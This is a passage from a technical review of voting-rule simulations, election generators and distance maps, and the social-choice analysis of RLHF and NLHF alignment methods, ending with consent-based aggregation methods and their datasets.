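A four-candidate example explains the collapse. The true order is ABCD, and a sincere poll matches it. A share e of voters mistakenly think B is better than A. Voters who prefer A submit ADCB, and those who prefer B submit BDCA. With points of 3, 2, 1 and 0, A averages 3 − 3e, B averages 3e and D gets 2 from everyone. D, the worst candidate, wins if e is between one third and two thirds.

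Laslier notes that this does not happen with three candidates, because there is no fourth candidate to move up. Green-Armytage and colleagues' three-candidate elections can show how often Borda is open to strategy, but not this kind of damage. The result depends on everyone reacting at once to the same poll, and it would be less severe if some voters were sincere.

Approval voting performs much better. In the shared-goal electorate with 11 voters and five candidates, Copeland's winner has an average true place of 1.73. When voters see the Copeland ranking and respond with strategic approval ballots, the winner's average place improves to 1.38.

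### One strategic voter

Ianovski and colleagues measure how much harm a strategic voter does under 15 positional rules and nine generators. Each setting below has ten voters, one of whom knows the other ballots and casts the ballot that gives them the best result. They generate 10,000 profiles for each setting.

One of their measures is the winner's total Borda score on the sincere rankings. If every voter is sincere, Borda maximises this score on every profile, so no other rule can score higher under any generator. This is no longer guaranteed if even one voter is strategic. The table shows which rules did best with 20 candidates.

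| Generator | Highest total Borda score | Best for the least satisfied voter |
|---|---|---|
| IC | Borda | Geometric, p = 0.5 |
| Spatial, 1 or 2 dimensions | Approval of top half | Approval of top half |
| Spatial, 5 dimensions | Borda points for top half only | Approval of top half |
| Mallows, φ = 0.8 | Geometric, p = 1.2 | Borda |
| Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Geometric with p above 1, plurality | Approval of top five |
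| Mixture of two Mallows models | Borda points for top half only | Approval of top five |

In a geometric rule with p above 1, each place is worth p times as much as the one below, which favours candidates whom many voters rank highly. With p = 0.5, the points from the bottom up are 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, so a candidate loses many points by being ranked last.

That makes the second kind of rule good at protecting the least satisfied voter when everyone votes honestly. But a strategic voter can exploit the penalty by ranking a popular candidate last, which works almost like a veto. IC was the only generator in the table under which this rule remained the best for its purpose.

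Approval of the top half does well in the spatial models because central candidates are in the top half of most ballots. These candidates lead by so much that the strategic voter can do little except choose among them.

In rankings by skating judges, most rules agreed on the best skater. Plurality resisted a strategic judge well, as it did a strategic voter in the Mallows model with φ = 0.5. Under Borda, a single strategic judge remained a threat until there were about 50 judges. Rules that penalize last place heavily remained vulnerable even with 100 judges.

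Results under IC also show why opportunities for strategic voting are a poor guide to the harm it does. Nearly every large IC election is open to strategy under most rules, but Ianovski and colleagues found that the loss of welfare was fairly small. When candidates have similar support, replacing one winner with another is easy and reduces welfare only slightly on average. Their test had one strategic voter out of ten, though, and a large group might do more damage.

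Strategic voting can make a rule perform better. Ianovski and colleagues describe simulations in which Aki Lehtinen gave voters noisy information about the candidates' support and had them maximise their expected utility. Plurality's utilitarian efficiency rose from about 35 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. Voters with a mild preference were less likely to vote strategically than those with a strong one, so the ballots carried some information about how strong preferences were. The gain was largest when utilities for different candidates were highly correlated. Strategic voting lowered Condorcet efficiency, however.

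## Choosing generators for a comparison

*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* records which generators researchers use. For its 2025 edition, Boehmer and colleagues searched the proceedings of three artificial intelligence conferences and found 179 papers with experiments on elections, up from 163 in the 2024 edition. The table gives the percentage of papers on ranked ballots that used each source, and many papers used more than one.

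| Source of preferences | 2024 edition (130 papers) | 2025 edition (140 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture (IC) | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| Mallows model | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| Spatial model | 20.0 | 23.6 |
| Urn model | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| Single-peaked generators | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| IC and nothing else | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The share of papers that relied on IC alone fell only because the total number of papers grew. The percentages correspond to 21 papers in the first edition and 22 in the second.

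Researchers sometimes choose generators that don't suit their purpose. Experiments with few voters and many candidates usually aim to recover a true ranking. IC has no true ranking to recover, yet Boehmer and colleagues found that it was even more common in these experiments than elsewhere, while the Mallows model was rare. *Drawing a Map of Elections* suggests that many researchers choose generators by intuition or copy earlier papers.

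The survey covers the type of ballot, the source of the votes, the size of the elections and the number of samples. Boehmer and colleagues did not rerun the experiments, so nobody knows how many published rule rankings would change under another generator. Many of the surveyed papers measure things like the running time of an algorithm rather than ranking rules. The survey also leaves out journals, where much of the older work on voting rules appeared.

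### Measuring the distance between elections

Adding a second generator helps little if it produces nearly the same elections as the first. *Drawing a Map of Elections in the Space of Statistical Cultures* (Szufa, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to check this. The method generates many elections, measures the distance between each pair, and plots them so that similar elections lie close together.

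The names of candidates and voters mean nothing in an artificial election, so the distance has to ignore them. The isomorphic swap distance does this by matching the candidates and voters of one election with those of the other in the way that gives the smallest total swap distance between matched voters' rankings. Dividing this total by n·m(m − 1)/4, for n voters and m candidates, makes the largest possible distance 1 when n is even.

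Profiles P and Q from the first section can serve as an example. P has 40 voters with the ranking ABC, 35 with CBA and 25 with BCA, while Q has 51 with ABC and 49 with BCA. Of the six ways to match the candidates, leaving the names alone works best:

- The 40 ABC voters in P match ABC voters in Q exactly.
- Of the 25 BCA voters in P, 14 match BCA voters in Q exactly. The other 11 have to match ABC voters, at two swaps each.
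- The 35 CBA voters in P match BCA voters in Q, at one swap each.

The total is 57 swaps out of a possible 150, so the distance is 0.38.

Three special elections serve as reference points. In the identity election, all votes are the same. In the antagonism election, half the voters have one ranking and the other half have the reverse. In the uniformity election, all rankings are equally common. The identity election is at distance 1 from both of the others because its single ranking disagrees with their votes on half of all candidate pairs on average.

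The swap distance takes too long to compute for large elections. Szufa and colleagues therefore proposed the positionwise distance, which compares only how often each candidate appears in each position. Across 4,950 pairs of small elections, it had a correlation of 0.937 with an exact distance that counts how many places candidates move.

The positionwise distance, though, ignores pairwise majorities, which matter when comparing voting rules. Suppose one election has two ABC voters and one voter for each of the other five rankings. Another has three ABC voters, two BCA voters and two CAB voters. Each candidate is ranked first, second and third as many times in one election as in the other, so the distance is zero and every positional rule gives each candidate the same score in both. But A is the Condorcet winner in the first election, by 4 to 3 against each rival, while the second has a majority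 cycle. A set of elections could look varied on a positionwise map and still contain hardly any cycles.

### Where generators and real elections fall

On the map in the guide, Mallows elections form a line from identity to uniformity, and IC elections lie at the uniformity end. IC elections cover only a small area of Szufa and colleagues' map, while urn elections are the most varied. The Conitzer generator produces elections very similar to those from a one-dimensional spatial model, but Walsh elections are closer to Mallows elections.

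Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2025), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, mapped real elections from PrefLib, with 3 to about 2,600 candidates and 4 to about 64,000 voters. They proved that no extension of the swap distance to different sizes can put all identity elections at distance zero from each other and do the same for antagonism and uniformity. They therefore compared elections on three scores instead:

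- Agreement is the average majority margin over all pairs of candidates.
- Polarisation measures how much better two rankings summarise the votes than one.
- Diversity measures how far voters remain from the nearest of a few summary rankings.

Most of the real elections fell between three groups of artificial ones: spatial elections with two to ten dimensions, Mallows elections with a normalised dispersion of 0.2 to 0.7, and urn elections with α between 0.2 and 0.5. The area around antagonism was empty. Another area contained many real elections but no generated ones, so even a broad set of standard generators misses some kinds of real election.

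Different rules can do better in elections that are close together on such a map. P scores 0.23 for agreement, 0.60 for polarisation and 0.19 for diversity, and Q scores 0.35, 0.65 and 0.13. They are 0.14 apart, compared with 1.43 between identity and antagonism. Yet Borda elects the Condorcet winner only in P, and plurality elects it only in Q.

Drawing the map on a flat page loses more information. At most three points in a plane can be equally far from each other, so the picture has to stretch or shrink some distances. *Map of Elections* includes tests of how much a picture distorts them. Szufa and colleagues treat the map as a source of intuitions, which researchers should check against the original distances.

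### Three aims

Boehmer and colleagues describe three approaches to choosing generators, and each leads to a different set.

A researcher who wants to cover the space of possible elections should include structured generators, even unrealistic ones, because they can expose failures that are otherwise hard to find. For single-peaked preferences, the guide recommends both the Walsh and Conitzer generators.

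A researcher with a known application should look for generators that produce elections similar to that application's data. For example, figure skating results lie close to Mallows elections on the PrefLib map, as one would expect when judges evaluate the same performances.

For general realism, the guide suggests the Mallows model, urn models with fairly low contagion and spatial models with several dimensions. Realistic here means similar to the data in PrefLib, which include Formula 1 seasons and web search results as well as political elections. This approach also leaves out the area around antagonism, so it would be a mistake for someone concerned about a sharply divided electorate.

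Merrill's five-candidate results show how much the aim of a comparison can matter. They cover random preferences and four spatial settings with uncorrelated issues, which is enough to show the effect but too few to represent the range of possible settings. The table gives average Condorcet efficiencies in per cent, weighting each setting equally.

| Aim | Settings included | Borda | Approval | Instant runoff |
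|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All five | 88.0 | 77.8 | 75.6 |
| Known application | Four issues, candidates as spread out as voters | 92.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| General realism | The four spatial settings | 88.8 | 80.5 | 72.5 |

Instant runoff comes first for the known application and last for the other two aims.

### Averages and their weights

An average over generators gives each one a weight. If generator k has weight w_k and rule f scores S_k(f) under it, the average is

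S(f) = Σ w_k · S_k(f),

and f finishes ahead of g when Σ w_k · [S_k(f) − S_k(g)] > 0. This is the same kind of sum as the one for a single generator. Averaging therefore amounts to using one new generator, which first picks one of the originals with probability w_k and then draws a profile from it. (For Condorcet efficiency, pooling the elections gives a slightly different result, because generators that produce more cycles count for less.)

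In Merrill's two-issue settings, instant runoff beats approval by 2 points when the candidates are as spread out as the voters, and loses by 37 when they are half as spread out. It therefore leads in a weighted average of the two settings only if the second has a weight below 2/39, or about 5 per cent. With four issues, instant runoff wins by 13 points in the first setting and loses by 10 in the second, so it leads if the second has a weight below about 57 per cent. Equal weights are not neutral if the average is meant to describe real elections, because they imply that candidates bunch together near the centre in half of them. Supporting that would require data on where candidates and voters stand.

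Borda beats approval in all five settings, so no choice of weights can reverse that result.

Researchers can also set weights without intending to. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, the mixed test set draws equally from 16 distributions. Eight of these are spatial models that differ in dimension, shape or the placement of voters, so half of the elections are spatial. Weighting the eight families of generator equally would reduce that share to one eighth. The spatial models gave such similar results that the researchers used only one to train their second set of neural networks, yet the mixture includes all eight. Szufa and colleagues' collection of 800 elections has 200 from the Mallows model, 180 from the urn model and only 30 from IC, and they acknowledge that some types may be overrepresented. This imbalance does little harm in a search for unusual cases, but it would affect an average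 over the collection.

The weights can also affect the design of new rules. A search for a positional rule that violates as few axioms as possible used the same mixture. With seven candidates and one winner, it found a rule with a violation rate of 0.8 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for Borda. A different mixture might have changed the points that the rule gives each place.

A single source can also change which rule has the higher average. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* reports how often each rule chose a statement within 0.01 of the ideal, on the paper's measure, for six political topics. With the topics weighted equally, choosing at random averages 70.0 per cent and instant runoff 65.6 per cent. Without the Electoral College topic, instant runoff leads by 70.2 to 69.7 per cent.

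The percentages suggest about 40 cases per topic, which would give instant runoff a standard error of 7 or 8 points. Instant runoff trails by 29 points on the Electoral College, too much to attribute to chance, but the gap on each of the other five topics is smaller than one standard error. The data therefore show that instant runoff did badly on one topic, but not that the order of the two methods really changes between topics.

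### A test protocol

The following protocol combines existing practice with inferences from the results above.

1. Choose the criterion, the aim, the generators and any weights before running the rules. The three aims come from the guide. Fixing the weights in advance is an inference: otherwise a researcher could pick them after seeing which rule they favour.
2. Run all the rules on the same elections, as Green-Armytage and colleagues did. Differences between rules then cannot come from one rule having drawn easier elections.
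3. Vary one parameter at a time. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) uses the Perturbed Culture, where a single parameter, θ, moves the electorate from near IC to unanimity. Durand likewise defines a rule's vulnerability separately for each combination of θ, number of candidates and number of voters.
4. Keep the numbers of candidates and voters fixed when changing the generator. This is an inference from results such as Merrill's, where plurality and approval changed places between three candidates and ten. The guide helps in choosing a size: it associates political elections with 2 to 20 candidates and at least 2,000 voters, and votes in institutions with up to 30 candidates and 30 to 2,000 voters. A separate experiment can then vary the number of candidates, with the normalised parameter for Mallows elections.
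5. Report every rule's score under every generator before giving an average. *Drawing a Map of Elections* supports this step by colouring each election on the map according to its result, which can reveal patterns that an average hides. Adding the break-even weights for close pairs of rules is an inference.
6. List each pair of rules whose order reverses between generators by more than sampling error. This is also an inference. A summary such as Kendall's tau can accompany the list, but it does not identify the pairs.

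For the last step, one rule must lead clearly under one generator and trail clearly under another. The usual threshold of about two standard errors is too low when there are many rules. If two rules are truly tied under both generators, the chance of a false reversal at that threshold is 2 × 0.025², or 0.125 per cent. With 54 rules there are 1,431 pairs, so about two false reversals would be expected if every pair were tied. For a pair tied under only one generator, the chance is higher, at up to 2.5 per cent.

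A threshold of about 4.3 standard errors keeps the chance of any false lead, across all pairs and both generators, below 5 per cent. If one of two rules succeeds and the other fails in 10 per cent of elections, a gap of one percentage point between their success rates needs about 18,500 elections per generator to reach this threshold.

If one rule clearly leads another under every generator tested, it also leads under any weighted average of them. The order could still reverse under a generator outside the set, or in real elections from the part of the PrefLib map that no standard generator covers. Including real ballots or survey answers, as the guide recommends, partly checks for this.

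## Assumed preferences in the theory of AI alignment

Developers aggregate preferences when they train a language model on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers pool these choices to fit a reward model that scores each answer, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. When people disagree, the scores determine whose preferences prevail, much as a voting rule does.

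Theorists have analysed how well RLHF does this, and their conclusions range from exponentially bad to nearly optimal. Their assumptions about people and data also differ.

### Fitting one reward to many people

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If answers x and y have rewards r(x) and r(y), a person chooses x with probability

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

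Two options with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and an option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance. The developers pick the rewards that make the pooled choices most probable. This treats everyone as a noisy copy of one person, much as the Mallows model treats voters' rankings as noisy copies of one ranking.

A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, sets out when the fitted rewards put answers in the same order as Borda. There must be unlimited data, each answer must be free to take any reward, and the two answers in each pair must be independent draws from the same distribution. The proof has two steps:

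1. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn answer equals its actual win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit.
2. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so answers with higher win rates have higher rewards. If every answer is equally likely to be drawn, the order by win rate is the Borda order.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by 3 to 2, but red gets the highest reward because it has seven one-to-one wins in total, against six for blue and two for green.

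If all three pairs are equally common, the rewards are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The table compares the model's predictions with the actual choices.

| Pair | Choose the first colour | Predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red and green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue and green | 60% | 78% |

Each colour's overall win rate is right, but every single pair is wrong, and the model reverses the majority between red and blue.

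Further training can magnify such errors. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its behaviour before this stage, called the reference policy. In theory, the trained model produces answer y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ), where π_ref(y) is that answer's probability under the reference policy and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the three colours start equally likely and λ is 0.1, red ends up about 21 times as likely as blue.

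Small changes to the procedure change the implied voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. The rewards then rank the options as Copeland's rule does, with blue first.

Real reward models also can't set each answer's reward separately, because they must score answers that nobody has judged. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is linear in an answer's features cannot reproduce Borda. Such a reward can even favour an answer over one that everybody prefers to it, which Borda never does.

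### Which pairs people see

The order of the rewards also depends on which answers people compare. Suppose green makes up a share g of the draws in the colour example. If a pair of identical colours counts as half a win, red's win rate exceeds blue's by 0.5g − 0.1. Red therefore gets the higher reward only if green makes up more than 20 per cent of the draws.

Near-duplicates can have this effect by accident. If a language model words the "green" answer in many ways and the developers sample all the versions, green's share goes up and red overtakes blue. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to define which answers count as close.

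When the developers do not draw the two answers independently, the rewards need not follow Borda. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows with a majority cycle how the rewards depend on the comparisons in the data. Suppose equal numbers of people hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If all pairs are equally common, the three rewards are equal. If people compare A with C less often than the other two pairs, A gets the highest reward, and if they compare them more often, C does. By symmetry, whoever chooses the pairs can put any of the three answers first.

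Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous models. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) warn in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this makes its ranking sensitive to which pairs are compared.

### Average utility in the worst case

Gölz and colleagues give each person their own utility function u, which assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. The person chooses x over y with probability σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model therefore describes each individual's choices, but not necessarily the pooled choices.

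The paper measures a method by its distortion, which is the same ratio used for voting rules, except that the best permitted policy replaces the best candidate. A method's guarantee is its distortion for the worst possible population, given unlimited data.

Borda's distortion is unbounded when people supply rankings, but random choices reveal something about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A person who is nearly indifferent between two answers chooses each about half the time, which brings the pooled win rate closer to one half.

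The main alternative to RLHF in this work is Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which has no reward model. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in one-to-one comparisons. Without a limit on training, NLHF always produces the Condorcet winner if there is one, and if majority preferences form a cycle, it randomises.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

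(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

NLHF achieves exactly this distortion. For RLHF without a limit on training, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of this expression. They also show that when β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice that of NLHF.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF, the best possible | Upper bound for RLHF, no limit on training |
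|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The population behind the lower bound has a minority with strong preferences and a majority with weak ones. With β = 5, about 20 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80 per cent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it 62 per cent of the time, so A wins exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer. The pooled data therefore give no way to tell A from the rest, even though its average utility is about 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. With many answers, any method will almost certainly miss A and choose an answer whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.5.

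RLHF can do much worse when there is a limit on how far training may move the model from the reference policy. Suppose again that β is 5, and that 3 per cent of people value B at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97 per cent value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. B beats C 3.6 per cent of the time and A beats C only 3.2 per cent of the time, because the 3 per cent strongly prefer B. If C makes up 99 per cent of the draws, almost all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C, so B gets a higher reward than A.

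This does no harm if the model can learn to produce C, which has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces C and splits its answers evenly between A and B. The limit then prevents the model from learning to produce C, and RLHF moves nearly all the probability to B, whose average utility is 0.03, compared with 0.194 for A. NLHF favours A because it uses the direct comparison, which A wins 71 per cent of the time.

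The loss is a factor of about 6.5. It grows to 500 if β is 10, A is worth 0.1 to the majority, and the minority is 0.02 per cent. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and can grow without bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. The guarantee for NLHF stays the same in all these settings.

The example with β = 10 requires C to make up more than 99.99 per cent of the draws while the model almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on a large difference between the answers in the data and those the model produces, and they leave open what happens when the two match.

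### Data that match the model

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) takes up that question. It shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. It examines RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the rewards within a fixed range. It measures the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy.

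In a regime termed representative, the distortion of RLHF is of order β · B, up to logarithmic factors. When the data and the reference policy match, the distortion is of order β, which no method can improve by more than a constant factor.

In the three-answer example with β = 5, answers A and B each supply half of the reference policy's answers but only 0.5 per cent of the draws, a hundredfold difference. The bound, also written B, is therefore at least ln 100, or about 4.6. Developers who ask people to compare pairs of the current model's own answers avoid the problem, but those who reuse comparisons of another model's answers may not.

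The result shows that RLHF avoids exponential failure when the data match, but the lower bound of about β still applies. NLHF therefore keeps its worst-case advantage of roughly a factor of two. Whether that advantage justifies changing methods depends on how often real populations resemble the worst case.

### Majorities and single labels

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) judge methods by majority preferences instead of average utility. They ask why RLHF works well in practice although it violates almost all the basic axioms of social choice. Two of these axioms are Condorcet consistency, which defines Condorcet rules, and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires that if the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the method returns that ranking (*Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, 2025). RLHF violates both in the colour example.

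According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues show that RLHF satisfies both axioms if a single evaluator labels each comparison. In symbols, write p(x, y) for the share of labels that favour x over y. Condorcet consistency requires that

if p(x, y) > 1/2 for every other answer y, then r(x) > r(y) for every other answer y.

With one label per pair, every p is 0 or 1. If each pair appears once, a Condorcet winner wins all its comparisons and also has the highest Borda score, so Borda no longer conflicts with the majority.

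This condition applies to how developers collect data, and it concerns the majority of labels, which may differ from the majority of people. Suppose a different random person labels each pair in the colour example. Red always beats green, but the label for red and blue favours red with probability 0.4, and the label for blue and green favours blue with probability 0.6. Red then wins both its comparisons 40 per cent of the time, blue wins both 36 per cent of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24 per cent. Because RLHF follows the labels, blue comes first only 36 per cent of the time, even though most people prefer it to either rival.

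The result therefore makes RLHF look better than the axioms suggest, but it gives no reason to prefer RLHF to NLHF. Without a limit on training, NLHF also chooses the Condorcet winner, with any number of labels per pair.

### Guarantees and typical results

A worst-case guarantee is the largest distortion over all permitted populations, so it does not depend on which populations are likely and needs no generator. It still depends on which populations are permitted and on how people choose. A typical-case result is an average over populations, so it needs a generator to weight them, as a voting rule's score does.

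The method with the better guarantee may do worse on most populations. In the colours example, suppose β is high enough that people nearly always choose what they prefer. The two supporters of red value it at 1 and blue at 0. The three supporters of blue value it at 1, red at v and green at 0. If all pairs are equally common, RLHF trains towards red, whose average utility is (2 + 3v)/5, and NLHF trains towards blue, whose average utility is 0.6. RLHF is better whenever v is above 1/3.

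The comparisons look almost the same whether v is 0.2 or 0.7, so the data cannot show which method is better. If a generator draws v uniformly between 0 and 1, RLHF averages 0.7 and is the better method two thirds of the time. RLHF would also do at least as well as NLHF on average if utilities were independent and uniformly distributed, the case in which Apesteguia and colleagues' theorem favours Borda. But NLHF is better if blue's supporters care only about blue.

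Claims about typical populations need the same scrutiny as simulations of elections. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites work by Liu and co-authors for the claim that a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This cannot be true of every population, since cycles vanish in large samples when the population's majorities form a strict ranking. A paper that makes such a claim should state the generator and the number of answers.

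Between the worst case and a full generator, an analysis can restrict the permitted populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, do this by measuring agreement. Let W* be the average utility of the best single policy for everyone, and M the average utility if each person could have his or her own favourite answer. With unlimited data, a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average has an average utility of at least

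W* − (k − 1)(M − W*),

where k is the best possible distortion in the table above. Suppose β is 5, W* is 0.80 and M is 0.85. The general guarantee promises only 0.80/2.53, or about 0.32. The new bound promises about 0.72, because a policy that is nearly everyone's favourite leaves little room for the hidden minority of the worst case.

Another restriction removes the loss. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that all the weight vectors have the same length. They show that one comparison per person is then enough to find an answer with nearly the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. Under the assumption, nobody can be nearly indifferent to everything. The researcher can also ask about any combination of features, so people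 who are indifferent in one comparison reveal strong preferences in another. The two papers differ mainly on whether such a restriction is reasonable.

### What to measure

The three papers do not contradict each other about how any method behaves for a given population and dataset. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch between the data and the model, while Oko and colleagues show how the loss depends on that mismatch. Xiao and colleagues use a different criterion. Choosing between RLHF and NLHF by average utility therefore requires information about the annotators and data that the theorems do not include.

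The difference between NLHF and RLHF depends on how reliably people choose, which β measures. If β is near 1, the guarantees without a limit on training are 1.08 for NLHF and at most 1.17 for RLHF, so the choice of method hardly matters. Comparisons alone are not enough to estimate β when people differ, because its value depends on the utility scale. A study would need both ratings and comparisons from the same people, and the ratings may not be comparable between people, which was also a concern with the survey elections.

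Another question is whether people with strong preferences are often outnumbered by people with weak ones. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, report a related finding by Shirali and co-authors that RLHF on pooled data departs from the average of individual choice probabilities by a term that depends on how widely preferences vary, which pooled choices do not show. To measure preference strength, Ge and colleagues suggest asking people whether a preference is strong or weak, as many preference datasets already do, and Halpern and colleagues mention response time as another possible signal.

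Asking each person a second question would also help. In the example where 20 per cent of people love A, suppose everyone compares A with two other answers and makes each choice independently. A person's two choices would go the same way, for or against A, 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for any other answer. Developers could therefore distinguish A from the other answers if they recorded who made each choice, but Ge and colleagues say that such datasets typically omit this. RLHF and NLHF could not use the information anyway, since both pool the choices.

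Developers can measure the mismatch between the data and the model without studying people, by counting how often each kind of answer appears in the comparisons and in the model's own output. Agreement is harder to measure because many people must rate the same answers. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees, and people would probably agree less about answers to contested moral or political questions than about coffee.

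## Testing value-aggregation methods on human and simulated stakeholders

Developers could combine people's values at other points besides training on pairwise choices. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists others, such as deciding whether to build a system at all, how to label its data and what objective to train it on. Anyone choosing an aggregation method for such a decision would want to test it on preferences like those of the people affected. For such tests, researchers have used people's own answers, preferences computed from those answers, and the answers of language models simulating people.

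### Consent instead of a single winner

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* which options a society should consent to, rather than which is best. Each voter has a utility for every option and approves those whose utility meets the voter's threshold. A method then admits any number of the options, from none to all. A developer might use such a method to decide which answers a language model may give, and leave the choice among them to a later step.

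The paper gives three reasons to exclude an option: too few voters approve it, it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Its experiments compare seven methods:

- The majority threshold admits every option that at least half the voters approve.
- The disapproval veto core (DVC) admits every option that no group of disapproving voters is large and united enough to veto.
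- The approval-weighted veto core (AWVC) does the same, but compares the group's size with the number of voters who approve the option instead of with the whole electorate.
- The disapproval Smith set (DSS) compares options in pairs. A voter counts for X over Y if he or she approves only X, or disapproves of both and prefers X. If one option beats all the others, DSS admits it alone, and if there is a cycle at the top, it admits the whole cycle.
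- A combined method applies DSS to the options that AWVC admits.
- Approval Relative Utilitarianism (ARU) admits an option if its average utility reaches the voters' average threshold.
- Minimise Margin of Disapproval (MMOD) admits the option whose utilities fall short of the voters' thresholds by the smallest total.

### Measuring minority protection

The veto core goes back to work by Hervé Moulin in the early 1980s. A group with 30 per cent of the voters should be able to rule out the worst 30 per cent of the options, provided its members agree on which these are. Under DVC, a group S blocks option c if every member disapproves of c and

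b > 1 − |S|/n,

where n is the number of voters and b is the share of options that every member of S prefers to c.

To measure how well an option respects this veto, Dong and colleagues ask how much larger or smaller the voters' veto power would have to be before some group could just block it. They call this the critical endowment:

ω*(c) = min (1 − b) / (|S|/n),

where the minimum runs over all groups of voters who disapprove of c. If ω* is below 1, some group can already block the option with its ordinary share of veto power. If nobody disapproves, ω* is infinite.

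Suppose three of ten voters disapprove of c, one of five options, and all three rank it last. Because all three prefer the other four options to c, b is 4/5 and ω* is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, so they can block c. If each of the three instead ranks a different option below c, they agree on only one option that is better than c. Then b is 1/5 and ω* is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, so c is safe even though the same number of people disapprove of it.

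A method fails minority protection in an election if it admits at least one option with ω* below 1. Profiles P and Q from the first section show how the methods can differ. Suppose every voter values a first choice at 1, a second at 0.3 and a third at 0. Voters approve their top two options in P, where the threshold is 0.3, but only their favourite in Q, where it is 0.6.

| Method | Admits in P | Admits in Q |
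|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | B, C (fails) | A (fails) |
| DVC | B | B |
| AWVC | B | Nothing |
| DSS | B | A (fails) |
| DSS applied to AWVC | B | Nothing |
| ARU | A, B, C (fails) | B |
| MMOD | B | B |

In P, 60 of the 100 voters disapprove of A and rank it last. ARU fails on P because A's supporters like it enough to raise its average utility to 0.4, above the threshold of 0.3. DSS fails on Q because a majority of 51 to 49 is enough for A to win every comparison. A generator that drew P with probability p would favour ARU when p is below 1/2 and DSS when p is above 1/2.

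DVC can't fail under any generator, because it admits only options with ω* of at least 1. AWVC divides a group's size by the number of voters who approve the option, which is never more than n, so it blocks everything DVC blocks and can't fail either. The combined method can't fail because it admits only options that AWVC admits. These scores, like the Condorcet efficiency of Condorcet rules, can be found without an experiment.

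AWVC also never admits an option that most voters disapprove of, because a group of disapproving voters that outnumbers the approving ones can always veto it. DVC can admit such options. In all nine of the paper's political elections, it admitted at least one candidate without majority approval, and the least popular candidate it admitted typically had only 4 per cent approval.

### The five datasets

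| Dataset | Elections | Voters | Options | Source of preferences | Source of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | Varies | 4 AI answers to an ethical prompt | Annotators' rankings | Every answer the annotator did not flag as unacceptable |
| Synthetic | 600 | 50 | 5 | Six standard generators | A random number of top places, or all options within a fixed distance |
| Political | 9 | Varies | Election candidates | Scores or rankings from French voting surveys | Voters' own approvals |
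| Kidney allocation | 60 | 301 | 100 artificial patients | Weights that people gave to eight features | Utility above zero |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 137 countries | 100 artificial policies | Weights fitted to choices about self-driving cars | Six variants |

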